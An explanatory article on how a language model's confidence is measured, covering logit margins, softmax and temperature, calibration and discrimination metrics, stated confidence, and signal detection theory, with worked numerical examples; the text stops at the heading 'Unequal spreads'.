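# Internal evidence margins and the confidence a language model expresses

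## What a language model's confidence is and how it is judged

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer questions in medicine, law, engineering and everyday life. Some of the answers are wrong, but they usually read as smoothly as the right ones. A model's confidence is a number or phrase meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. If this confidence is reliable, a clinic could act on the answers that score high and send the rest to a doctor.

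A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. The first uses the scores the model computes for the possible answers before it gives one, and measures the gap between the highest score and the others. The second is to ask the model how sure it is. Experiments can test whether the gap and the model's reply agree with each other and with the facts, but this requires some definitions.

### From scores to an answer

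Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. When a question has lettered options, researchers look at the step where the model is due to give a letter, and they usually keep only the logits of the option letters.

Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year, and the model's logits for the four options are 6, 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one, then dividing each result by the sum of the four results, here 461.7.

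| Option | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mercury | 6 | 403.4 | 0.874 |
| B. Venus | 4 | 54.6 | 0.118 |
| C. Mars | 1 | 2.7 | 0.006 |
| D. Jupiter | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The evidence margin is the leading logit minus the logit of the strongest rival, so here it is 6 − 4 = 2. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged. With a margin of 2, the odds of Mercury over Venus are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, whatever the other options' logits are. The leading probability, however, also depends on those other logits. If Mars also had a logit of 4, the margin would still be 2, but Mercury's probability would drop from 0.87 to 0.79.

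The word "margin" has other uses in the literature. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), it means the gap between the top two probabilities, which is 0.76 here. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), it means the gap between log-probabilities, which equals the gap between logits because softmax uses the same divisor for both options.

To produce text, software either takes the highest-scoring token every time or samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Before sampling, it usually divides the logits by a number called the sampling temperature; a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. In a hundred draws on the planet question, Mercury would come up about 87 times and Venus about 12, though the logits are the same on every draw. A model can therefore give a wrong answer by chance even when the right one has the highest score.

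### Six readings of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the answer probability, which is the probability its output distribution gives to the answer it chose. This is 0.87 if the model chose Mercury and 0.12 if it sampled Venus. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) computes it as above, using only the four answer letters.

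This works when the answer is a single token. For longer answers, such as "George Washington", researchers often use the sequence log-probability, which is the average of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. They average because the product of the probabilities keeps shrinking as answers get longer. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68, while the average logarithm is −0.13, which converts back to 0.88 per token. Cacioli (2026) relies on this measure in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and concedes that it captures fluency as well as the quality of the answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false statement in which every word follows naturally from the last.

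A third method asks the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "True" is its confidence, written P(True). P(True) tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks.

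Sample agreement is the share of samples that give the same answer when a researcher asks the model the same question many times. It can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. For free text, a person or another model has to decide which answers mean the same. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. On the planet question, agreement on Mercury would settle at 0.87, the same as the answer probability, so it would add no information. Agreement does add information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the logits at the end of one run depend on the reasoning in that run, while agreement averages over many runs. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the randomness comes from sampling, and that treating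 it as the model's uncertainty about the world is a further assumption that needs its own support.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model produces when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this statement as tokens with their own logits, so a stated "90%" need not match an answer probability of 0.9. Stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The three methods gave nearly unrelated rankings of the answers, with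 correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the choice, even though answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

Confidence expressed in phrases is also hard to judge, because someone must decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence that an expression conveyed. For English, the two marks were 23 percentage points apart on average.

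The sixth reading is taken from the activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute before the logits. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from them, such as whether the answer will be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which probes separated right from wrong answers moderately well on items where stated confidence did little better than chance. Probes need labelled examples, and their results call for caution. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict disagreement among samples, and on factual questions these worked from very early layers. But in nine of eleven cases a classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well or better, so the probes may have learned which questions look hard.

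These methods differ in how much access to the model they need. They are usually divided, as in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), into white-box methods, which use token probabilities or internal states, and black-box methods, which use only the text. Stated confidence and sample agreement are black-box. Answer probability, sequence log-probability and P(True) need token probabilities, though a researcher can estimate P(True) roughly by asking the true-or-false question many times. Probes need activations, so in practice they require a model whose weights the researcher can run.

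Some companies' interfaces return only the probabilities of a few top tokens. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* used the five most likely tokens, which may not include every option letter. Of 12,672 samples, 12,344 yielded a margin and 261 yielded only a lower bound, because fewer than two letters were among the five. In those 261 samples the model favoured one answer most strongly, so guessing their margins would distort the top of the scale.

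### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure is calibrated if its numbers match the share of answers that are right: of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

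ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins; going from fifteen to ten moved the ECE of one probe in the study by Ghosh and colleagues from 0.050 to 0.034.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, calls this ability sensitivity and distinguishes it from the criterion, the level of evidence at which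 an observer acts.

Cacioli uses two invented models to show that a model can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Model A's confidence is 90% on every question, and 90% of its answers are right. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

| Model | Share right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
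| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.074 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not help a user find the one answer in ten that is wrong. Model B's confidence identifies every error, and its miscalibration is also easier to correct. Anyone with a record of model B's past answers could relabel 95% as "right" and 60% as "wrong". Relabelling cannot separate model A's right answers from its wrong ones because it gives them all the same confidence.

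The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It responds to both properties, and one can split it exactly:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error here is a squared version of the gap in ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.090 = 0.090. Model B scores 0.074 − 0.160 + 0.160 = 0.074, since its resolution cancels the uncertainty and leaves only the calibration error.

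Real models show a milder form of this pattern. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence had half the ECE of sample agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After conversion to probabilities, the stated values stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much as model A's stay at 90%.

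A model's calibration also depends on the set of questions it is tested on. Matta and colleagues stress that a measure can be calibrated over a whole benchmark and poorly calibrated on parts of it. If model A were right on 98% of history questions and 82% of chemistry questions, in equal numbers, its constant 90% confidence would be too low for history and too high for chemistry, but its overall ECE would still be zero.

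### Early work, 2017 to 2023

Calibration was a concern before today's language models, and in 2017 researchers studied it mostly in image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer and more accurate networks were worse calibrated than a small one of an older design. They attributed part of this to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. To correct the miscalibration, they divided all the logits by one number, now called a calibration temperature, which they fitted on held-out examples. On one 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any answers.

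In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that their largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as it saw the lettered options before choosing. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration worse. Further training on human feedback did too, although using a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to attach statements such as "90% confidence" to its answers. By their account, this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated confidence in words.

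By 2023 the most popular models were commercial products whose makers did not release token probabilities, so researchers asked the models to state their confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for several models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the frequencies of sampled answers. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for frequencies. Asking for two guesses with a probability each lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.050. Because the frequencies came from ten samples per question rather than token probabilities, the result is little evidence about logits. Terranova and colleagues (2026) did measure logits, on multiple-choice questions, and found them the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst.

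Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, got less encouraging results from asking models to state their confidence. The stated numbers fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was well below them. White-box methods did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522, but neither score is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Three questions to keep apart

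In papers, "whether models know what they know" may mean whether the evidence margin tracks correctness, whether stated confidence tracks the margin, or whether stated confidence tracks correctness. Each question requires a different comparison.

The obvious way to test whether the margin tracks correctness is to check whether answers with larger margins are right more often. But easy questions raise both the margin and the chance of a right answer, so a positive result might show only that the margin reflects difficulty. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) therefore also require that answers with larger margins be right more often among questions of equal difficulty.

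Stated confidence can be compared with the margin without knowing which answers are correct. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the answer probability as their internal measure. They check separately whether stated and internal confidence rise and fall together and whether their values are close, and they use the word "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness. This distinction matters in their task on humorous misspellings of names, where stated and internal confidence moved together unusually well but accuracy was rather low. Both signals may have followed how familiar a name looked.

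Stated confidence may not correlate positively with correctness, even if it correlates positively with the margin and the margin correlates positively with correctness. For example, if both of those correlations are 0.6, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

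## How softmax and temperature turn a margin into a probability

For a question with two options, the evidence margin and the answer probability determine each other once the temperature is known. With more options, the margin only sets limits on the probability.

### Two options

Call the leading option's logit a, its rival's logit b and the temperature T. After division by T, softmax gives the leader a probability of

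p = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(a/T) gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

where m = a − b is the evidence margin. The rival's probability is 1 − p, so the odds on the leader, p / (1 − p), come to e^(m/T). The natural logarithm of those odds is m/T. With two options, then, the margin divided by the temperature is the log-odds of the leading answer.

At T = 1, a margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 8 gives 0.9997. Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but this hardly changes a probability that is already close to 1. Doubling the margin from 4 to 8, for example, raises the probability by only about 0.02.

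### More than two options

Every further rival adds a term to the formula. If g_j is the leader's logit minus the logit of rival j, then

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−g_j/T))

and the smallest of these gaps is the margin. In the planet question, with logits of 6, 4, 1 and 0, Mercury's gaps are 2, 5 and 6.

| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.982 | 0.874 | 0.667 |
| Venus | 0.018 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
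| Mars | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| Jupiter | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

The options rank in the same order in every column. As T approaches zero, Mercury's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all four probabilities approach 0.25.

The margin alone no longer determines the leader's probability, but it still limits the range. No rival can be closer than the margin, so the probability is lowest when all the rivals are that close and highest when all but one are far behind. With four options, a margin of 2 and T = 1, the probability must lie between 0.71 and 0.88. The leading logit alone sets no such limits, because a logit of 6 could go with rivals at 5.9 or at −20. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses this contrast to argue for the margin as a guide to how much correction an answer's confidence needs.

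### Sampling temperature and calibration temperature

Dividing by T serves two purposes. A sampling temperature changes which answers the model produces as it generates text. In a hundred draws on the planet question, the model would answer Mercury about 98 times at T = 0.5 and about 67 times at T = 2. Researchers apply a calibration temperature after the answers are recorded, and it changes only the probabilities attached to them.

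In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.0 but computed its confidence with a calibration temperature of 3.3. If the margin were 3.3, the model would give the leading answer 96% of the time, but its recorded confidence in that answer would be 73%.

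Researchers find a calibration temperature by searching for the T that makes the model's probabilities best fit the outcomes on questions with known answers. Suppose a model has a margin of 8 on every two-option question in a set and is right on 88% of them. The log-odds of 0.88 are about 2, so the best T is about 8/2 = 4. Real margins vary between questions, so researchers fit a single T to all of them together. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a T of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The table gives the two-option probability at that value.

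| Margin | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

Sampling at the calibration temperature would be a mistake because it lowers accuracy. If the leading answer is right 88% of the time and the rival is right the other 12%, a model that always gives the leading answer scores 88%. If it instead samples at the calibration temperature of 4.1, it gives the leading answer 88% of the time and the rival 12% of the time, so its expected score falls to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%.

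Fitted temperatures above 1 mean that the raw probabilities were too extreme. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on medical exam questions and fitted temperatures from 3.4 to 10.9. One of them, Qwen2.5, had a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. A temperature of 8.7 cut its ECE on these questions from 0.39 to 0.07. The other model, Jais, which specialises in Arabic, also ended up with a low ECE, but its confidences were less useful because, after scaling, nearly all of them on the Arabic questions lay close to its overall accuracy of 31%.

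### Sampling as noise added to the logits

Sampling from softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and choosing the largest total. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Each noise value is G = −ln(−ln U), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) traces this result, the Gumbel-max trick, to Luce in 1959 and Yellott in 1977.

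The quantity E = −ln U is an exponential waiting time with an average of 1, and G = −ln E. The total for an option with logit z is then z/T − ln E, which is largest for the option with the smallest E × e^(−z/T). That product is also an exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at a rate of e^(z/T). Among several independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here that is e^(z/T) / Σ e^(z_k/T), the softmax probability.

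Multiplying every total by T does not change which is largest, so the model chooses the option with the largest z + T × G. In this form, the logits keep their original values and the temperature scales the noise. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states this equivalence.

Suppose the noise on one draw of the planet question is −0.5 for Mercury, 2.1 for Venus, 0.3 for Mars and 1.0 for Jupiter. At T = 1 the totals are 5.5, 6.1, 1.3 and 1.0, so the answer is Venus. At T = 0.5 the same noise is halved, which gives Mercury 5.75 and Venus 5.05, so the answer is Mercury.

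In a choice between two options, only the difference between their noise terms matters, and at T = 1 that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Mercury's margin of 2 over Venus is 1.1 standard deviations at T = 1 and 0.55 at T = 2. Raising the sampling temperature thus makes the choice less dependable without changing the evidence behind it, at least for a one-token answer. The size of the noise is a software setting. It is the same on every question, easy or hard, and carries no information about what the model has learned.

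A calibration temperature can be read similarly, although calibration samples no noise. *Improving Training and Inference of Face Recognition Models via Random Temperature Scaling* (2022) treats it as the amount of uncertainty to assume in the scores. Scores of 2.1, 1.0 and 0.6 lead to the same choice as scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.3, but noise would overturn the second choice more easily. At T = 1, the top choice has a probability of 0.64 in the first set and 0.42 in the second.

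### Does temperature change the ranking of answers?

The common claim that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps confidences in the same order is exactly true for two options. At any temperature T, the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)) rises with the margin m, so ranking answers by probability is the same as ranking them by margin. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, rely on this for yes-or-no tasks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues make the claim about four-option questions, which this argument doesn't cover.

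Rounding can still give different margins the same confidence. Sun and colleagues round confidences to four decimals when they count the distinct thresholds a score offers. At T = 1, margins of 10 and 12 both give confidences that round to 1.0000, but at T = 4 they give 0.924 and 0.953.

With more than two options, a larger margin between the top two logits doesn't always give the leader a higher probability. For example, suppose that on one four-option question, one rival's logit is 1 below the leader's and the other two are too low to matter. On another, all three rivals are 1.5 below the leader. At temperature 1, softmax gives the leader a probability of about 0.73 on the first question and 0.60 on the second, even though its margin is larger on the second.

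| Question | Margin | Leader's probability at T = 1 | Leader's probability at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One close rival | 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Three rivals | 1.5 | 0.599 | 0.993 |

At T = 1, the model is less confident on the second question, because that question's three rivals together take more probability than the first question's single, closer rival. At T = 0.25, the model is more confident on the second. The order of the two confidences switches at about T = 0.46, where e^(−1/T) equals 3e^(−1.5/T). Lowering the temperature past this point lowers AUROC if the first answer is right and the second wrong, and raises it if the reverse is true.

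As T falls, the nearest rival's term in the sum increasingly outweighs the others, and the ranking by probability becomes the ranking by margin. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the ranking by margin never changes with temperature, since dividing every logit by T also divides every margin by T. At very high temperatures, the leader's probability depends on its lead over the average option, which can produce a different order again. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images, ranked A, B, C at T = 1; B, A, C at T = 0.3; and A, C, B at T = 3.

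It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A pair of inputs switches order at the temperature where two sums are equal and then stays in its new order, so every pair with a switching point between the old temperature and the new one can affect AUROC. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the condition for a switch but concludes that it affects a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because it counts only those for which the sums are equal at the chosen temperature and leaves out pairs that have already switched.

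Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, tested ten small image classifiers with ten possible answers, using the gap between the top two probabilities as confidence. Raising the temperature substantially reduced the average AUROC, from 0.841 at T = 1 to 0.805 at T = 5 and 0.784 at T = 30, without changing the answers. At T = 30, the gap between two probabilities is almost proportional to the gap between their logits, so 0.784 is roughly the AUROC of the margin alone. The other eight logits evidently helped to identify errors in these networks.

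The difference was smaller in Mariya's two language models. For Qwen2.5, the leading probability at T = 1 had an AUROC only 0.002 higher than the margin's in both languages. For Jais, the difference was 0.015 to 0.016. Qwen2.5's leading probabilities were close to 1 on most questions, so a temperature of 1 was probably low enough to rank its answers in almost the same order as the margin. Since changing T can change the ranking, a researcher who cares mainly about discrimination can choose T to improve it. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* does this by tuning T on a measure of ranking, and the resulting T may not give the lowest ECE.

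### The overall level of the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two options with logits of 20 and 18, or 30 and 28. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 either way. They argue that the higher pair reflects more evidence. A model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, may produce the same probabilities as one trained on it 3,000 times with the answers split equally, but the second model's probabilities are based on far more evidence.

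*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, replaces softmax with an output layer that gives each option a non-negative amount of evidence. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible sets of probabilities for the options. With two options and 2 units of evidence for each, the expected probability of either is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 200 units for each, the expected probability is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.02.

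Sensoy and colleagues train a network to produce such amounts of evidence. Ma, Chen and colleagues instead use the largest logits of an ordinary language model as the amounts, without this training. To measure missing knowledge, they add 1 to each option's logit and divide the number of options by the total. This gives 0.050 for the lower pair and 0.033 for the higher. They multiply the result by a measure of how evenly the evidence is divided and call the method LogTokU. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, LogTokU's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80 on six Llama models, 2 to 8 points above the best alternative they tried.

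Other work reports similar gains. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, average the raw logits of the generated tokens and group the answers by meaning. When every sampled answer to a question has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. On such questions, their method had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. But they compared it only with semantic entropy, not with token probabilities, which also vary among these questions. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a score based on the size of the raw logits was best or close to best for most combinations of model and dataset. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to closed models by using the logits of an open model trained to imitate their answers.

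The main objection to these methods is that training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores they use. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) makes this objection for energy-based models, which give each option a score that is low when the option fits, much like a logit with its sign reversed. The usual training losses depend only on differences between the scores for the same input. Adding a constant to all of those scores changes neither the loss nor the predictions, so four bad options can receive the same scores as four good ones. If the overall level is still informative, that is due to regularities that training happens to produce.

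Ma, Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They rewrite the standard loss as an evidential loss plus terms that penalise large logits, and conclude that training does constrain the scale. The algebra is correct, but the added terms cancel, so raising all the logits by the same amount still does not change the loss. The gradient, which determines how training pushes each logit, shows the same thing. It is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, and these sum to zero. Training may still indirectly tie the logit level to how familiar an input is, for example through a penalty on large weights. Showing this would require comparing answers with equal probabilities but different logit levels.

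It is also unclear how to convert a logit into an amount of evidence. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any softmax classifier fits a simplified evidential framework if e raised to the power of each logit is treated as the evidence. By that rule, the pair at 30 and 28 has about 22,000 times as much evidence as the pair at 20 and 18. If the logits themselves are treated as the evidence, it has about 1.5 times as much. The proof holds however the network was trained, so it cannot show that either figure measures what the network has learned.

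Direct comparisons are less favourable to total evidence. *UT-ACA* (2026) tests detectors of unreliable tokens in the output of Llama 3.1 8B. A trained evidential detector was right 71% of the time when it used relative probabilities and 58% when it used the total amount of evidence.

Marín's remedy is to add a "none of these" answer whose score is always zero, and to train the model on lists in which no option fits. Given a request about an alarm and three unsuitable options, softmax over the options alone assigned each about a third of the probability, while ZeroPoint put essentially all of it on "none of these". In Marín's tests, most of the improvement came from the training examples, and the fixed zero added a little.

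Raw logits can also contain a bias towards particular options. *TriScore* (2026) describes image classifiers that give some classes higher logits whatever the picture shows, and subtracts each class's average logit to correct for this. Such a bias distorts both the margin and the softmax probabilities, because it differs between options and so doesn't cancel as a shared constant would. The language model Jais chose option C on 60% of Mariya's Arabic questions, although C was correct on only 24%.

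### Why a free-text answer has no single margin

Lettered options give the margin a clear meaning, because each answer has one token and the alternatives are known. In free text, the same answer can take many forms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.28 and "phone" 0.35. If we treat each word as a separate answer, "phone" leads "computer" by a margin of ln(0.35/0.30), or 0.15. If we combine "computer" and "PC", their total of 0.58 leads "phone" by ln(0.58/0.35), or 0.51.

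This competition cannot always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that when a researcher scores a fixed list of written options, the top option stays on top if the total probability of all strings off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and the strings off the list total 0.15, giving all of that 0.15 to the second option would raise it only to 0.45.

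Jais often answered Arabic questions with Arabic letters, and the Latin letters A, B, C and so on held only 48% of its probability on average. When Mariya added the Arabic letters' probabilities to those of the Latin ones, their combined share was 93%, and the model's chosen option changed on 35% of the questions. Accuracy rose only from 0.297 to 0.308, so someone looking at accuracy alone would have had little reason to suspect that the margins and many of the answers depended on which letters were counted.

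A longer answer has a margin at every token, and that margin may be between two equally good continuations. When Ma, Chen and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been correct. In *UT-ACA*'s token test, the margin between the top two logits identified unreliable tokens with an accuracy of just 56%.

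Token margins do not add up to a margin for the whole answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "George" with probability 0.6 and "Lincoln" with probability 0.4, and follows "George" with "Washington" or "Bush" with probability 0.5 each. Software that always takes the most likely token will start with "George". But "George Washington" and "George Bush" each have a probability of 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 for "Lincoln".

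Extra words lower an answer's total probability even when they add nothing to its meaning, as *ChemAU* (2025) notes. Averaging the log-probabilities corrects for length, but predictable words can then make an uncertain one harder to detect. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.5, its average converts back to 0.5 per token. If the model puts three predictable words in front of it, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, the figure rises to 0.83, even though the original word still has a probability of 0.5.

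## How signal detection theory models confidence

Softmax turns any margin into a probability, and signal detection theory gives conditions under which that probability is right. Psychologists have used the theory for about seventy years to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and researchers now use its measures to compare the confidence of language models.

### Two overlapping bell curves

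Suppose a language model reads film reviews and labels each one positive or negative. For each review, the evidence x is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Positive reviews tend to produce higher values than negative ones, but some reviews are mixed or sarcastic, so the two sets of values overlap. The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that each set follows a normal distribution and that both distributions have the same standard deviation.

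Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. It is convenient to measure x in units of the spread and to put zero halfway between the averages, which then lie at +d'/2 and −d'/2. The model labels a review positive when x is above a criterion, c. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that it labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive:

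hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. If z is the inverse of Φ, a single pair of rates is enough to recover both quantities:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The table shows three criteria for d' = 1.5, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
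|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.894 | 0.401 | 0.747 |
| 0 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.773 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.106 | 0.747 |

A higher criterion gives fewer false alarms and fewer hits, but d' is 1.5 in every row. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) explain in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that people raise their criterion for a response when they learn that the response is rarely correct or that giving it wrongly has worse consequences. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The area under it is Φ(d'/√2), which is 0.86 here.

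### When a margin gives the right confidence

The two curves also determine how likely a label is to be right. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the odds that a review with evidence x is positive are the height of the positive curve at x divided by the height of the negative one:

odds = e^(−(x − d'/2)²/2) / e^(−(x + d'/2)²/2)

The logarithm of this is half the difference between (x + d'/2)² and (x − d'/2)². The difference is 2d'x, so the log-odds are d' times x. When the criterion is zero, the sign of x decides the label, and the log-odds that the label is right are d' times the size of x:

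confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d'|x|))

A model with d' = 1.5 is right on about 77% of reviews overall and about 82% of those where the evidence is 1 or −1.

| Size of the evidence | d' = 0.5 | d' = 1 | d' = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

This is the two-option softmax formula with |x| as the margin and d' in place of 1/T. On this evidence scale, the temperature that makes confidence correct is 1/d', or 0.67 when d' is 1.5. Softmax at a temperature of 1 gives the confidence values in the middle column, which are too low for a model with a d' of 1.5 and too high for one with a d' of 0.5.

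Real logits can have any scale. Suppose the logit differences average 6 for positive reviews and −6 for negative ones, with a spread of 8. Then d' is 12/8, again 1.5. A margin of 8 is one unit of spread, so the label is right 82% of the time, but softmax at T = 1 gives a confidence of 0.9997. The correct temperature is the spread of the logit differences divided by d', here 8/1.5 or about 5.3. It equals 1 only if the spread equals d', in which case the margin is already the log-odds.

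Using a single temperature also assumes that d' is the same for every question. Suppose half the reviews are plain, with a d' of 3, and half are ambiguous, with a d' of 0.5, and the spread is 1 for both. When the evidence is 1, the label is right 95% of the time on plain reviews and 62% of the time on ambiguous ones, or 77% overall. A confidence based on the margin alone has to be the same for both kinds of review, so the best it can be is 77%. A better one would also have to account for how reliable the evidence is on each review. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether language models compute a probability that accounts for reliability or simply use the strength of the raw evidence, because strength and reliability varied together in their experiments.

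### Unequal spreads

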